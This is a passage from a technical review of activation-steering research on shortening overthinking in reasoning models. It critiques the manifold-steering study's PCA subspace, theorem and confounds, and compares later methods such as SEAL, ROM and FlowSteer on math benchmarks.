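Huang and colleagues studied four models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Three are based on Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and one on a Llama model with 8 billion. Each model gave five answers to each of 20,000 mathematics questions from a public training set, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer.

For each model, the researchers kept 500 "redundant" cases and 500 "concise" ones, using the thresholds for length and hesitation words described in section 1. In every redundant case, the model ran out of tokens before finishing its answer.

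They then recorded one activation per case, at a different point in each group. For a redundant case, they cut an answer off at the word "wait" and recorded the activation there. For a concise case, they gave the model only the question and the marker that opens its reasoning, and recorded the activation before the model wrote anything.

To find a steering direction, they drew 100 cases from each group, removed outliers, computed the difference-in-means direction r, from concise to redundant, and scaled it to length 1. They then projected it out of the activations, as in section 5, but with an adjustable strength α:

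h′ = h − α(r·h)r

Strengths below 1 only shrink the component along r, and strengths above 1 reverse its sign. The direction r came from a single layer, but the edit was applied at every layer and token.

### From a stalled direction to a subspace

At low strengths, steering the 7B model along r shortened its answers to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. As the strength increased, the answers stopped getting shorter, and beyond 1.5 they grew almost as long as they had been without steering. Some of the output was nonsense. When asked what power of 4 equals 8, the steered model wrote a 1 followed by a long string of zeros.

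Huang and colleagues suspected that r was a mixture of two perpendicular parts:

r = r(overthinking) + r(other)

They called the second part interference noise. To separate the two, they applied PCA to the activations and found that the first ten components held over 70% of the variance. They took the span of these components as the manifold, projected r onto it and rescaled the result to length 1:

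r′ = Pr / ‖Pr‖

They then replaced r with r′ in the same edit and report that the savings now kept growing as the strength increased. On MATH500, the 7B model's answers were already shorter at a strength of 0.1. At 0.5 they were 77% shorter, but accuracy had begun to fall. They finally chose strengths of 0.7 for the 1.5B model, 0.5 for the 8B model and 0.3 for the other two.

### What the steering achieved

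The table gives accuracy (in per cent) and the average number of tokens per answer, without and with steering. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and AIME 2024 is a difficult competition.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 76.7 → 77.2 | 2,035 → 593 | 76.4 → 78.6 | 4,762 → 3,458 | 26.7 → 30.0 | 11,352 → 10,134 |
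| Qwen 7B | 87.5 → 87.6 | 1,143 → 440 | 88.2 → 88.4 | 3,824 → 2,239 | 50.0 → 53.3 | 10,784 → 8,457 |
| Llama 8B | 82.7 → 82.8 | 1,217 → 542 | 87.8 → 88.0 | 4,009 → 2,873 | 33.3 → 50.0 | 11,278 → 9,457 |
| Qwen 14B | 93.2 → 93.6 | 742 → 438 | 92.8 → 92.8 | 3,496 → 2,074 | 66.7 → 63.3 | 9,986 → 8,132 |

The results are most impressive on GSM8K, where the 1.5B model used 71% fewer tokens and was no less accurate, so on average most of what it had been writing was unnecessary. On MATH500, the 7B model used 41% fewer tokens (42% in the paper's rounding). On a fourth set of problems, AMC 2023, the savings ranged from 12% to 26%, again without loss of accuracy.

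The direction also worked outside mathematics, saving 12–27% of tokens on programming problems and graduate-level science questions with accuracy roughly unchanged. In Huang and colleagues' example, steering the other way made the model check itself repeatedly. The edit takes hardly any computation, and the 7B model's average time per MATH500 problem fell from 1.74 to 1.05 seconds.

The changes in accuracy on AIME are much less informative because it has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. The gains for the 1.5B and 7B models and the loss for the 14B model are one problem each. The Llama model solved five more problems, but it also solved four more with each of the study's two rival methods, SEAL (another steering method) and Dynasor (which stops a model once its answer seems settled). So the Llama model's low score without steering may have been partly bad luck.

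*To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports standard deviations of 8–13 points on AIME 2025, which also has 30 problems. With variation that large, even a gain of 16.7 points from one comparison is weak evidence.

Manifold steering used fewer tokens than the other two methods in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, Huang and colleagues tuned manifold steering on MATH500, one of the four benchmarks, and ran the other methods at their published settings, so the GSM8K results are a fairer test than the MATH500 results.

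### A result that depends on the layer

Huang and colleagues also used MATH500 to choose the layer that supplies the direction. Here are the results for the two smaller models:

| Source of direction | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 76.4 | 4,762 | 88.2 | 3,824 |
| Layer 1 | 76.6 | 4,472 | 88.4 | 3,685 |
| Layer 5 | 77.0 | 4,434 | 88.0 | 3,665 |
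| Layer 10 | 76.4 | 4,223 | 88.2 | 3,701 |
| Layer 15 | 57.6 | 1,469 | 84.4 | 2,713 |
| Layer 20 | 74.8 | 3,930 | 80.6 | 1,906 |
| Layer 25 | 67.4 | 1,179 | 72.2 | 1,070 |
| Layer 27 | 78.6 | 3,458 | 88.4 | 2,239 |

They conclude that later layers work better, but the table shows a less regular pattern. Directions from early layers hardly changed the output, while those from layer 25 shortened it drastically and made both models much less accurate. Only directions from layer 27 made the output much shorter while preserving accuracy. The 14B model showed a similar difference, with 82.4% accuracy at layer 45 and 92.8% at layer 47, but in the Llama model the last two layers tested gave similar results.

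Part of this irregularity may come from the steering strength. Huang and colleagues do not report tuning it separately for each layer, and a strength that suits layer 27 could be too high for layer 25. A fairer test would vary the strength at each layer and compare the layers' accuracy at the same reduction in tokens.

The layer chosen in all four models was the last one tested, which is probably the model's last layer. Activations there are about to be converted into next-token probabilities, so the direction may partly encode word choice, such as which words usually follow "wait" or open a solution. Making hesitation words less likely would shorten the output, but it would not show that the model represents overthinking itself.

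### What separates the two groups

The activations in the two groups differ in more than overthinking:

| | Redundant | Concise |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | "Wait" | The line break after the opening marker |
| Position | Partway through a long trace | Before the first word of reasoning |
| Question | All five attempts ran out of tokens | All five attempts finished quickly |

Each of these differences can produce a direction on its own. Activations also depend strongly on the current token (Section 2). Huang and colleagues compared different hesitation words and found no significant difference between their activations, which is some evidence that "wait" is typical of such words. A stronger test would compare "wait" with an ordinary word at the same depth in the same trace.

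Activations also contain information about a token's position in the reasoning trace. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) divides traces into ten equal parts and reports that a linear probe can predict roughly which part a token is in from its activation, though less accurately in longer traces. Comparing activations from the middle of a trace with those from its beginning would therefore produce a direction even if no trace contained any overthinking.

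Difficulty may be the most serious problem, because it directly affects reasoning length. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares hard and easy questions at the marker that opens the reasoning, before the model has written anything. The difference between their average activations grows with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the number of extra reasoning tokens the harder questions need. Steering against the direction of this difference also shortens reasoning. Huang and colleagues' direction could therefore work partly by making the model treat every question as easy. That would help on GSM8K, where most questions are easy, but hurt on questions that need long reasoning.

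Their labels also do not establish that the reasoning in the redundant group was needless. A model that runs out of tokens five times may be unable to solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues pruned models, setting many of the weights to zero to reduce the computing power needed to run them, and then searched the models' unfinished traces for the correct answer. With 60% of the weights removed, 41% of the 7B model's unfinished traces on MATH-500 problems already contained the answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. By the stricter definition in section 1, these traces were overthinking, but most of the others were not. The proportion could be quite different in models that have not been pruned.

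Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, wrongly describe these data as verbose and concise answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues didn't use that design, which would have removed the difference in difficulty.

Nguyen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in their own experiment. They took traces that already contained enough to give the correct answer, cut them at the start of a later paragraph and let a pruned model continue several times from the same point. Some continuations finished and others ran until the limit. For each starting point, they subtracted the average activation of the unfinished continuations from that of the finished ones, then averaged these differences across starting points. Both groups had the same problem and preceding text, so differences in the problem or that text could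 not explain the resulting direction. The continuations may still differ in wording, since a model about to finish writes different words from one repeating itself.

### What the ten components capture

If 1,000 activations were pure noise in the 7B model's 3,584 dimensions, ten components would explain only about 2% of their variance. The reported figure is over 70%, so the activations do have structure, but several things other than overthinking could have produced that structure.

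One is the gap between the groups. As the two-group example in section 2 showed, pooling can make activations look low-dimensional when neither group is. If the gap supplies a share s of the pooled variance and lies along one component, the other nine components need to hold only this share of the variance within the groups:

(0.7 − s) / (1 − s)

With s at 20%, they need to hold 62.5%. With s at 50%, they need only 40%, and at 70% they need none.

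The paper is unclear about whether the published curve includes the gap. According to the text, the PCA covered both groups, but according to the caption, the curve shows only the redundant group. If the caption is right, the gap doesn't affect the curve, but every activation comes from the word "wait" in a trace that never finished. Such a narrow sample would probably have a low linear dimension whatever the model was doing. Either way, the figure needs a comparison with equally narrow samples unrelated to overthinking, such as activations at the word "therefore" in concise solutions.

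A few very large coordinates could also account for much of the variance. Li, Bergner and colleagues found such coordinates in layer 20 of the 1.5B model, where they ruined the training of the team's steering method until the team rescaled the data. If one of that model's 1,536 coordinates had a standard deviation of 40 and the others had a standard deviation of 1, a single component would hold 51% of the variance.

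Even a reliable ten-dimensional subspace may not contain the direction that matters for a behaviour. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reports an example involving corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in which the direction of greatest variance was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated examples with and without the trait. PCA-based steering performed worst of the methods the paper compared.

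Huang and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues' work on circular features to justify the step from activations to overthinking. That work found that particular concepts, such as weekdays, form low-dimensional shapes, but it did not show that all of a model's activations lie on one low-dimensional manifold, or that the ten leading components of a sample contain every difference a researcher might care about.

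### The missing term in the theorem

The equation r = r(overthinking) + r(other) is true for every subspace, because any vector can be split into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. The claim about overthinking is only in the labels given to the two parts. To justify these labels, Huang and colleagues offer a theorem about the expected size of the outside part.

Their proof treats r, before scaling to length 1, as the difference between two sample averages. Let δ be the true difference between the groups, which one would find with unlimited samples. The sample difference is then

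r = δ + e

where e is sampling noise that averages to zero. The size of the outside part follows in three steps:

1. Project both terms to get (I − P)r = (I − P)δ + (I − P)e.
2. Square the length. This gives ‖(I − P)δ‖², plus ‖(I − P)e‖², plus a term that multiplies the two parts together.
3. Take the average over many samples. The mixed term disappears because e averages to zero.

Treating P as fixed, the result is

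E‖(I − P)r‖² = ‖(I − P)δ‖² + tr[(I − P)(W₁/n₁ + W₂/n₂)]

Here W₁ and W₂ are the covariance matrices within the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are their sample sizes, and tr sums the diagonal of a matrix, which for a covariance matrix gives the total variance.

The published theorem has only the second term. Its proof gives the groups different averages but then omits that difference from the calculation. Omitting it is correct only if (I − P)δ = 0, meaning the true difference lies entirely inside the subspace. That is reading (b) in section 1, which the paper set out to show.

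For example, suppose the true difference is (3, 4), the subspace is the first axis, and there are enough samples to make the noise negligible. The part outside the subspace is (0, 4), which has a squared length of 16, but the published formula incorrectly gives 0.

The published formula also uses the covariance of the pooled data in place of W₁ and W₂. The pooled covariance includes the gap between the groups, so any part of the gap outside the subspace counts as noise in the formula.

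The missing term could be large. Let T be the total variance of the pooled activations. The eleventh component accounts for at most T/11, because the ten before it are at least as large. For two groups of equal size, a gap between their means adds a quarter of its squared length to the variance. The squared length of the gap outside the subspace can therefore be as much as 4T/11, or about 0.36T. The true value may be far smaller, but the theorem does not justify assuming it is zero.

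### How much noise there can be

Sampling noise is easier to bound. If the ten components hold at least 70% of the pooled variance, at most 0.3T lies outside them. With 100 cases per group, the expected squared length of the noise outside the subspace is at most

0.3T × (1/100 + 1/100) = 0.006T

(The limit is slightly higher if the outlier filter removed some of the cases.)

Whether this matters depends on the size of the gap. If the gap accounts for a share s of the pooled variance, its squared length is 4sT. The table shows how far noise of 0.006T would tilt the direction away from the true one.

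| Gap's share of the variance | Noise as a share of the squared gap | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75% | 5° |
| 5% | 3% | 10° |
| 1% | 15% | 21° |
| 0.15% | 100% | 45° |

The noise is a serious problem only when the gap accounts for about 1% of the variance or less. Huang and colleagues' plots show the groups clearly separated in the middle and late layers, so the gap probably accounts for more than that.

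Their explanation is also easy to test, because sampling noise shrinks as the sample grows. They had 500 cases in each group but used only 100 from each to compute the direction. Using all 500 would cut the squared length of the noise to a fifth, and using 5,000 per group would cut it to a fiftieth. If sampling noise caused the savings to stall, the unprojected direction should improve steadily with more data and eventually work as well as the projected one. If the savings still stalled, the part outside the subspace would have to be a real difference between the groups, such as the difference between "wait" and a line break.

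The nearest existing evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who built directions from 50, 75 and 100 samples per class and from their full set. They tested these directions in 16 settings, using two models, four levels of pruning and two benchmarks. On average, the models finished as many answers with the 50-sample direction as with the full-set direction. Accuracy was about 3.3 points higher with the full-set direction, but it had an advantage because they had chosen the steering strengths for it. Small samples therefore seem good enough to control when a model stops, but they may still cause some side effects, which would fit a mild version of Huang and colleagues' explanation.

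The explanation also has a problem whether the gap is large or small. If the gap is large, PCA on the pooled data will place most of it inside the leading components, so the projection will hardly change the direction, and it is hard to see why such a small change should fix the steering. If the gap is small, the projection can change the direction a great deal, but it may remove part of the true difference as well as noise. The cosine similarity between r and r′ would show which case applies, but Huang and colleagues do not report it.

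### Does the interference grow through the layers?

A second theorem says that the part outside the subspace shifts the activations, and that later layers amplify the shift. But the proof's own calculation gives this size for the average shift:

α|s| × √(‖Pr‖² + ‖(I − P)r‖²)

In this formula, s is the average component of the activations along r. The square root is always 1 because r has length 1, so the formula does not depend on the size of the outside part. The projected direction also has length 1, so the same formula applies to it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a smaller shift after projection.

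The paper assumes in its proof that each layer amplifies a shift by a factor greater than 1, but it does not derive that factor or measure it in any of the models. If every shift grew this way, useful changes would grow as well as harmful ones. In the experiments on basins in section 6, layers tended to pull disturbed activations back towards ordinary ones, which is closer to the opposite of amplification.

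### Why the strengths are hard to compare

A simpler explanation for the plateau is that strong steering leaves nothing more to remove. The edit acts after every layer, so its effects accumulate. Suppose a model has 28 layers, and each adds 1 to the component along r. Without steering, the component ends at 28. The table shows its final value with steering.

| Strength | Final component |
|---|---|
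| 0.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.33 |
| 2.5 | About 51,000 |

Even a strength of 0.3 removes 92% of the component here. Increasing it beyond 1 only reverses what is left, and beyond 2 every edit makes the component larger. These numbers are only illustrative, because real layers add unequal amounts and would react to the edits. Still, even a perfect direction should reach a plateau, and it could push activations off the manifold at high strengths. But this can't fully explain the plateau if the projected direction kept working at strengths where the original had stalled, as Huang and colleagues report.

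But edits of equal strength can change an activation by different amounts. At one layer, an edit of strength α along direction r changes activation h by a length of α|r·h|. Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8), the subspace is the first axis and the activation is (10, 1). The activation's component along r is 6.8. After projection and rescaling, the direction is (1, 0) and the component is 10, so the projected direction changes the activation by 47% more at the same strength. The projected direction would often produce the larger change in practice, because PCA selects directions along which activations vary a lot.

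A better comparison would test each direction at many strengths and plot accuracy against tokens saved. If the projected direction were more accurate at every level of savings, the size of the edit alone could not explain the improvement.

### Controls that would test the explanation

Projection did improve control in the experiment, since the original direction stalled on MATH500 and the projected one kept reducing the length. Three controls could show whether the improvement has anything to do with a manifold of overthinking, but Huang and colleagues report none of them:

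- **A different subspace.** They could project r onto ten random dimensions, but this would leave a nearly random direction and so would be easy to beat. A harder test would use the ten leading components of activations from unrelated text. If these worked equally well, the benefit would come from keeping to directions with high variance, and the subspace would not be specific to overthinking.
- **The complement alone.** They could steer along (I − P)r, rescaled so that the edits are the same size. If this part is only noise, it should not shorten reasoning any better than a random direction does. If it does shorten reasoning, the projection has discarded something useful.
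- **A varying number of components.** They chose ten because these held over 70% of the variance, but that threshold says nothing about behaviour. Results for 1, 2, 5, 20 and 100 components would show whether ten is special.

The last control matters because every edit moved an activation along a single line. The other nine dimensions helped determine that line's direction, but the experiment did not test the effect of moving activations along them. The results therefore support one useful direction but don't show that overthinking has ten dimensions.

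### How the claim fares on each reading of "confined"

**(a) All activations lie near a small set.** The ten components hold most of the variance in this sample, but as much as 30% may lie outside them. One model in Section 2 needed nearly all its dimensions, including many with little variance, to predict text well, so 30% is too much to ignore. The sample also covers only two kinds of token. The flat version of this reading is at best a rough approximation for these activations, and the PCA does not test the curved version.

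**(b) The average difference lies in the subspace.** This is plausible but not very informative. If the PCA covered both groups, as the text indicates, the average difference helped determine the subspace. The theorem assumes this reading without proving it, and the share of r inside the subspace is not reported. Even if that share were 100%, the difference could reflect position or difficulty.

**(c) The subspace is sufficient.** This reading has the best support. Edits along one line within the subspace removed up to 71% of the tokens without reducing accuracy, and they also worked on programming and science questions. But showing full sufficiency requires the patching test from section 5, which nobody has reported for this subspace. The evidence supports the weaker claim that editing along one direction in the subspace is enough to greatly shorten reasoning in these four models.

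Huang and colleagues did not test changes outside the subspace, so they have not shown that overthinking is confined to it, and their layer results give some reason to doubt that it is. In the 7B model, directions from layers 15, 20 and 25 also shortened the output substantially, with some loss of accuracy. Unless those directions nearly coincide with the one from layer 27, reasoning length also responds to changes outside the subspace. A monitor that tracked only the subspace's ten components could therefore miss some overthinking.

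## What later experiments show about overthinking

Huang and colleagues compared activations at the word "wait" in unfinished traces with activations at the start of short ones, so the direction they found could reflect position, difficulty or wording as well as overthinking. Later experiments, which mostly use more closely matched comparisons, confirm that a few directions can control how much a model checks its work, but they provide little evidence that needless reasoning has its own compact region.

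### Is overthinking one behaviour?

SEAL, a steering method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025, sorts the paragraphs of a trace into three kinds. Execution carries out the next calculation, reflection checks an earlier one, and transition switches to another approach. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe how SEAL turns this into a steering vector:

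1. Use keywords such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively" to find the paragraphs of reflection and transition.
2. Record the activation at the first token of each paragraph.
3. For each problem, take the average activation for reflection and transition, and subtract the average for execution.
4. Average these differences over all problems and scale the result to length 1.
5. While the model writes, subtract a multiple of this vector at paragraph boundaries.

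Both groups come from the same traces, so problem difficulty can't explain the difference between them. But SEAL merges reflection and transition into one vector, so it doesn't test whether they need separate ones. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) notes that Venhoff and colleagues built separate difference-in-means vectors for backtracking and uncertainty in 2025. However, two vectors don't prove that there are two mechanisms, because the directions for different kinds of refusal in section 5 were far apart but had nearly the same effect.

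Vitenko's own experiments, on Qwen3-1.7B, give better evidence that overthinking has several parts. Vitenko compares two directions for reducing doubt, D and N. D is the difference between the mean activation just before an ordinary paragraph and the mean just before one that starts with "Wait". N comes from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds an activation from the description. Vitenko took 35 points in a single trace where the model was about to doubt its work, replaced the part of each description that predicted the next words with a sentence about continuing the solution, and averaged the resulting changes in the rebuilt activations.

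At the same strength, directions N and D each removed about 90% of the paragraphs that opened with doubt. But N reduced the median reasoning length by 55%, and D reduced it by only 27%. The test used one answer to each of 150 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. Expressions of doubt are therefore only part of what makes reasoning long.

Doubt may not lie along a single axis either. Steering along −N at a quarter of full strength nearly doubled the number of doubtful paragraphs, from 29 to 53 per answer. Vitenko also built a direction from descriptions that predicted "Wait, let me double-check that." This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.02 with N and didn't clearly increase doubt at any strength. One possible reason is that the model was already about to doubt at all 35 points, so these edits could add little doubt.

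### How reliable are the labelled steps?

The quality of a steering vector depends on the examples used to build it. SEAL assumes that a keyword marks a point where the model has settled on checking its work or changing course. Zhuang and colleagues tested this by cutting traces at 541 such points and letting the model continue ten times from each. On average, only 16.7% of the continuations showed the behaviour again. They class 93.3% of the points as unstable, and build their own vector only from points where at least eight in ten continuations repeat the behaviour.

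Their argument for this filter treats each activation as a sum:

h = zδ + context + noise

Here δ is the direction of the behaviour, and z is 1 if the model has settled on the behaviour and 0 if it has not. If z is 1 at a share p of the points, averaging gives pδ, so a low p leaves a weak signal. Filtering raises p at least about fivefold, from 0.167 to 0.8 or more. But it leaves only about 36 of the 541 points, so the noise in their average is almost four times as large. By this rough calculation, filtering improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5.

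Filtering still helped in practice. On MATH-500, DeepSeek's 1.5B Qwen model solved 60.8% of problems without steering, 73.4% with SEAL, and 78.4% with a vector that combined filtering with the removal of question-specific directions. These gains are inflated because the test cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the same model scored 76.4% without steering in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Much of the improvement probably came from more answers finishing within the 4,096-token limit.

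Keywords can also be far more reliable than this. In 200 correct traces from Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko chose a point just before a paragraph that started with "Wait". When the model generated a new continuation from that point, it expressed doubt in the first sentence of the next paragraph 96.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% at ordinary points. Vitenko's model and labelling rule both differed from Zhuang and colleagues', so either could explain the gap. A researcher should measure this rate for each new model before building a vector.

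### What PCA adds to a reflection direction

Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, offer the closest independent test of Huang and colleagues' projection. They take the difference in means between reflective and non-reflective tokens and project it onto the leading PCA directions. They then remove the part along μ, the average of all the activations scaled to length 1, which they call the general-reasoning direction. Like Huang and colleagues, they steer by shrinking the component along the resulting direction, d. They remove 30% of it, and only in layers where this reliably reduces reflection. The table shows the effect of leaving out a step, for Qwen3-30B-A3B on 198 graduate-level science questions.

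| Direction | Tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 70.7% |
| Full method | 20.9% | 70.7% |
| Without PCA | 15.8% | 71.2% |
| Without removing the average | 43.4% | 67.2% |

PCA increased the savings by about five percentage points, with one fewer question answered correctly. This improvement is useful but much smaller than the one Huang and colleagues reported, where PCA overcame a complete stall. PCA also didn't separate reflection from the general-reasoning direction. Their overlap was 0.033 before the projection and 0.039 after it. Removing the average reduced the overlap to 0.0004, about the same as for a random direction.

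If this overlap is a squared cosine, as the value for random directions suggests, the original direction was already about 80° from the average. Such a small correction probably halved the savings because the average activation is long, so even a small overlap gives every token a large component along d. Suppose this component is 22 for reflective tokens and 18 for the rest. Removing 30% then subtracts 6.6 from one and 5.4 from the other, so the edit is nearly the same for every token. If the components are +2 and −2 after the correction, the edits are small and have opposite signs. The correction may therefore work by preventing a large constant shift, not by protecting general reasoning, since any set of activations has an average, whether or not the text contains reasoning.

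Hu and colleagues also measured how edits spread through the model. For 43 of the 44 layers they tested, the change was larger at the final layer than at the edited layer. This fits the assumption behind Huang and colleagues' second theorem, that later layers amplify a shift. But activation norms also grow with depth, so the change may not have grown relative to the activations.

### Is there a signal apart from position?

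Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROM*, looked for overthinking at the point where it begins. They used another language model to split each response into separate attempts at the problem, and marked the end of the first correct attempt. They took the 20 tokens before this mark and the 20 after it in 61 responses to MATH500 problems, and trained a linear probe on Qwen3-8B's layer 32 activations to tell the two groups apart. They tested the probe only on responses that were not used to train it.

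| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activations | 85.9% |
| Position in the trace and response length | 50.3% |
| Activations, with the effect of position removed | 86.4% |
| Activations, with the mark moved to an unrelated place | 48.5% |
| Single words and word pairs | 63.4% |
| Activations, with the effect of these words removed | 84.6% |

This is a large improvement on the 2025 comparison, because both groups come from the same part of the same response. The position-only result was almost certain to be near chance, because the two windows are adjacent. Even with these controls, the probe could be detecting the end of any attempt, since the window before the mark usually states an answer and the window after it starts something new.

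Wang and colleagues compared the ends of correct and incorrect attempts, which use similar wording. The probe's average overthinking score was 0.80 after correct attempts and 0.36 after incorrect ones. A new probe trained on 725 endings, only 29 of them from incorrect attempts, distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.54 for a classifier given only the words. In the 11 responses where an incorrect attempt was followed by a correct one, the AUROC was 0.85, with a lower bound of 0.71.

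So the activations carry a signal that position and wording don't explain. It may indicate that the answer is correct, like the correctness directions in section 5, rather than that further reasoning would be useless. The two nearly coincide under this labelling, because everything after the first correct answer counts as overthinking. Also, QwQ wrote the text and Qwen3-8B only read it, so the probe results don't show what Qwen3-8B represents while it writes its own reasoning.

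For practical use, Wang and colleagues trained a larger detector that reads the whole trace so far. When its score passes 0.5, the system goes back to the last sentence or line break and prompts the model for a final answer. On 100 MATH500 problems, this cut Qwen3-8B's average length from 4,569 tokens to 2,412, and accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 90.3% without the detector. When they replaced the detector's memory with a linear classifier, it rarely triggered, and the average length was 4,105 tokens. A linear boundary can separate tokens on either side of one mark, but it did poorly as a monitor over whole traces.

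### Which kind of reasoning is compact?

*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (Hou, Li and You, 2026) reports nearly the opposite of the 2025 findings. In its PCA plots, efficient steps form a concentrated cluster, and ordinary steps, many of them redundant, scatter around it.

Hou and colleagues began with 300 problems from the MATH training set. For the ordinary examples, they gave DeepSeek's 1.5B Qwen model only the question. For the efficient ones, they also gave it the correct answer and an instruction to be concise, and kept only the solution it wrote after its reasoning. They then fed both kinds of text back through the model after the same prompt and recorded the activation at the blank line after each step.

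The region of efficient reasoning comes from these activations as follows:

1. Project every activation x onto k PCA directions, which gives z = Ux.
2. Sort the ordinary steps into eight clusters.
3. For each cluster, find a flat boundary that separates it from the efficient steps.
4. Shift each boundary until a chosen share of the efficient steps lies on the inner side.
5. Keep the points that are on the inner side of all eight boundaries.

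During generation, the method checks the activation at each blank line. If z lies outside the region, it finds the nearest point z* inside and makes the edit

x′ = x + Uᵀ(z* − z)

For example, if the only boundary is z₁ ≤ 1, a point at (3, 2) moves to (1, 2), and a point at (0, 2) stays where it is. The part of the activation outside the PCA subspace never changes, so any information it contains about the problem remains.

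On MATH500, the method worked best with 8 to 16 PCA dimensions. Using fewer left out useful information, and using many more added noise. This range is close to Huang and colleagues' ten components, but it doesn't mean efficient reasoning has 8 to 16 dimensions, because a cluster can be small and still spread in every direction.

The region is also less enclosed than the plots suggest. Enclosing a region in k dimensions takes at least k + 1 flat boundaries. Hou and colleagues used eight boundaries in 10 to 16 dimensions, so the region extends without limit in at least two directions and as many as eight. Every correction is a combination of the eight vectors perpendicular to the boundaries. The experiment therefore shows control through at most eight directions, still more than the single direction Huang and colleagues tested.

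How the examples were made could explain much of the clustering. The efficient steps come from polished solutions that the model wrote with the answer already known, while the ordinary ones come from exploratory reasoning in longer texts. Polished writing is more uniform than exploration, even when the exploration is useful. A fairer comparison would use short, correct traces that the model wrote without help, and match the steps by position.

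Hou and colleagues also measured how far each ordinary trace lay from the region. This distance had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the trace's length, and incorrect traces tended to be further away. But they had used the same traces to draw the boundaries, and difficult problems could increase both distance and length.

The steering results are strong. The table gives accuracy (in per cent) and average tokens, without and with steering.

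| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 1.5B | 81.5 → 83.1 | 1,489 → 853 | 82.1 → 83.2 | 4,476 → 2,949 | 17.3 → 26.7 | 11,811 → 8,502 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 90.9 → 91.3 | 1,129 → 716 | 91.6 → 92.2 | 3,647 → 2,599 | 26.9 → 39.0 | 11,209 → 9,042 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.9 → 95.4 | 2,476 → 1,168 | 95.2 → 95.8 | 4,587 → 3,550 | 60.2 → 67.1 | 16,835 → 14,809 |
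| Qwen3-14B | 95.6 → 96.4 | 1,433 → 1,011 | 96.2 → 96.8 | 4,559 → 3,510 | 67.1 → 70.4 | 16,019 → 13,144 |

Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, including those testing programming and science, and the savings ranged from 12% to 53%. The AIME figures average 16 attempts at each problem, so they are more reliable than most. Some of the gain on AIME may come from traces that would otherwise have run out of tokens. A region built from easy school problems or science questions also helped on competition mathematics and code, so the method doesn't need a region built from the subject being tested.

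Hou and colleagues' method and Huang and colleagues' both shorten reasoning by editing about ten PCA dimensions, but the two papers disagree about which behaviour is compact, probably because their samples differ. Huang and colleagues took all their redundant activations from the word "wait", which would make those activations look alike, while Hou and colleagues included every kind of ordinary step. Hou and colleagues also found that edits worked better in middle to deep layers than in the last ones, whereas Huang and colleagues took their direction from the last layer they tested.

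### Is one shift enough?

SEAL moves every activation it edits by the same amount, so it can match the average of concise reasoning but not its spread. Suppose verbose activations have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 along some direction, and concise ones have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding 5 to the verbose activations corrects the average but leaves the standard deviation at 3.

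Li and colleagues' method, FlowSteer, moves each activation by a different amount. To train it, they pair verbose activations with concise ones and draw a straight line between each pair. A small network learns the average direction and speed of the lines passing near each point. Its output then guides a verbose activation along a path, usually curved, to the concise group. A further term pushes activations towards that group when the network alone would barely move them.

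Li and colleagues compared FlowSteer with SEAL at the same layer and tokens, using the same training data. In the table, distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of points differ. Token counts and accuracy are averages over five benchmarks.

| Model | Steering | Distance to concise activations | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 1.5B | None | 565 | 6,936 | 44.2% |
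| DeepSeek Qwen 1.5B | SEAL | 386 | 5,341 | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 1.5B | FlowSteer | 98 | 5,083 | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | None | 577 | 5,327 | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | SEAL | 517 | 4,605 | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | FlowSteer | 105 | 4,181 | 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | None | 653 | 5,446 | 81.4% |
| QwQ-32B | SEAL | 540 | 5,072 | 82.4% |
| QwQ-32B | FlowSteer | 60 | 4,922 | 87.1% |

FlowSteer matches the concise activations far better than SEAL does, though Li and colleagues measured this on the problem set that also supplied the training data. The two methods differ much less in their effect on behaviour. In the 7B model, SEAL closes only 10% of the distance between verbose and concise activations but achieves 63% of FlowSteer's token savings. Most of the difference between verbose and concise activations therefore seems to have little effect on output length.

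The averages also depend heavily on AIME, which has only 30 problems but counts as much as each of the other benchmarks. For the 7B model, AIME accounts for 70% of the tokens that FlowSteer saves beyond SEAL and about 90% of the extra accuracy. That accuracy gain on AIME amounts to two more problems solved in a single run. On MATH500, FlowSteer saves 64 more tokens than SEAL, and accuracy is the same.

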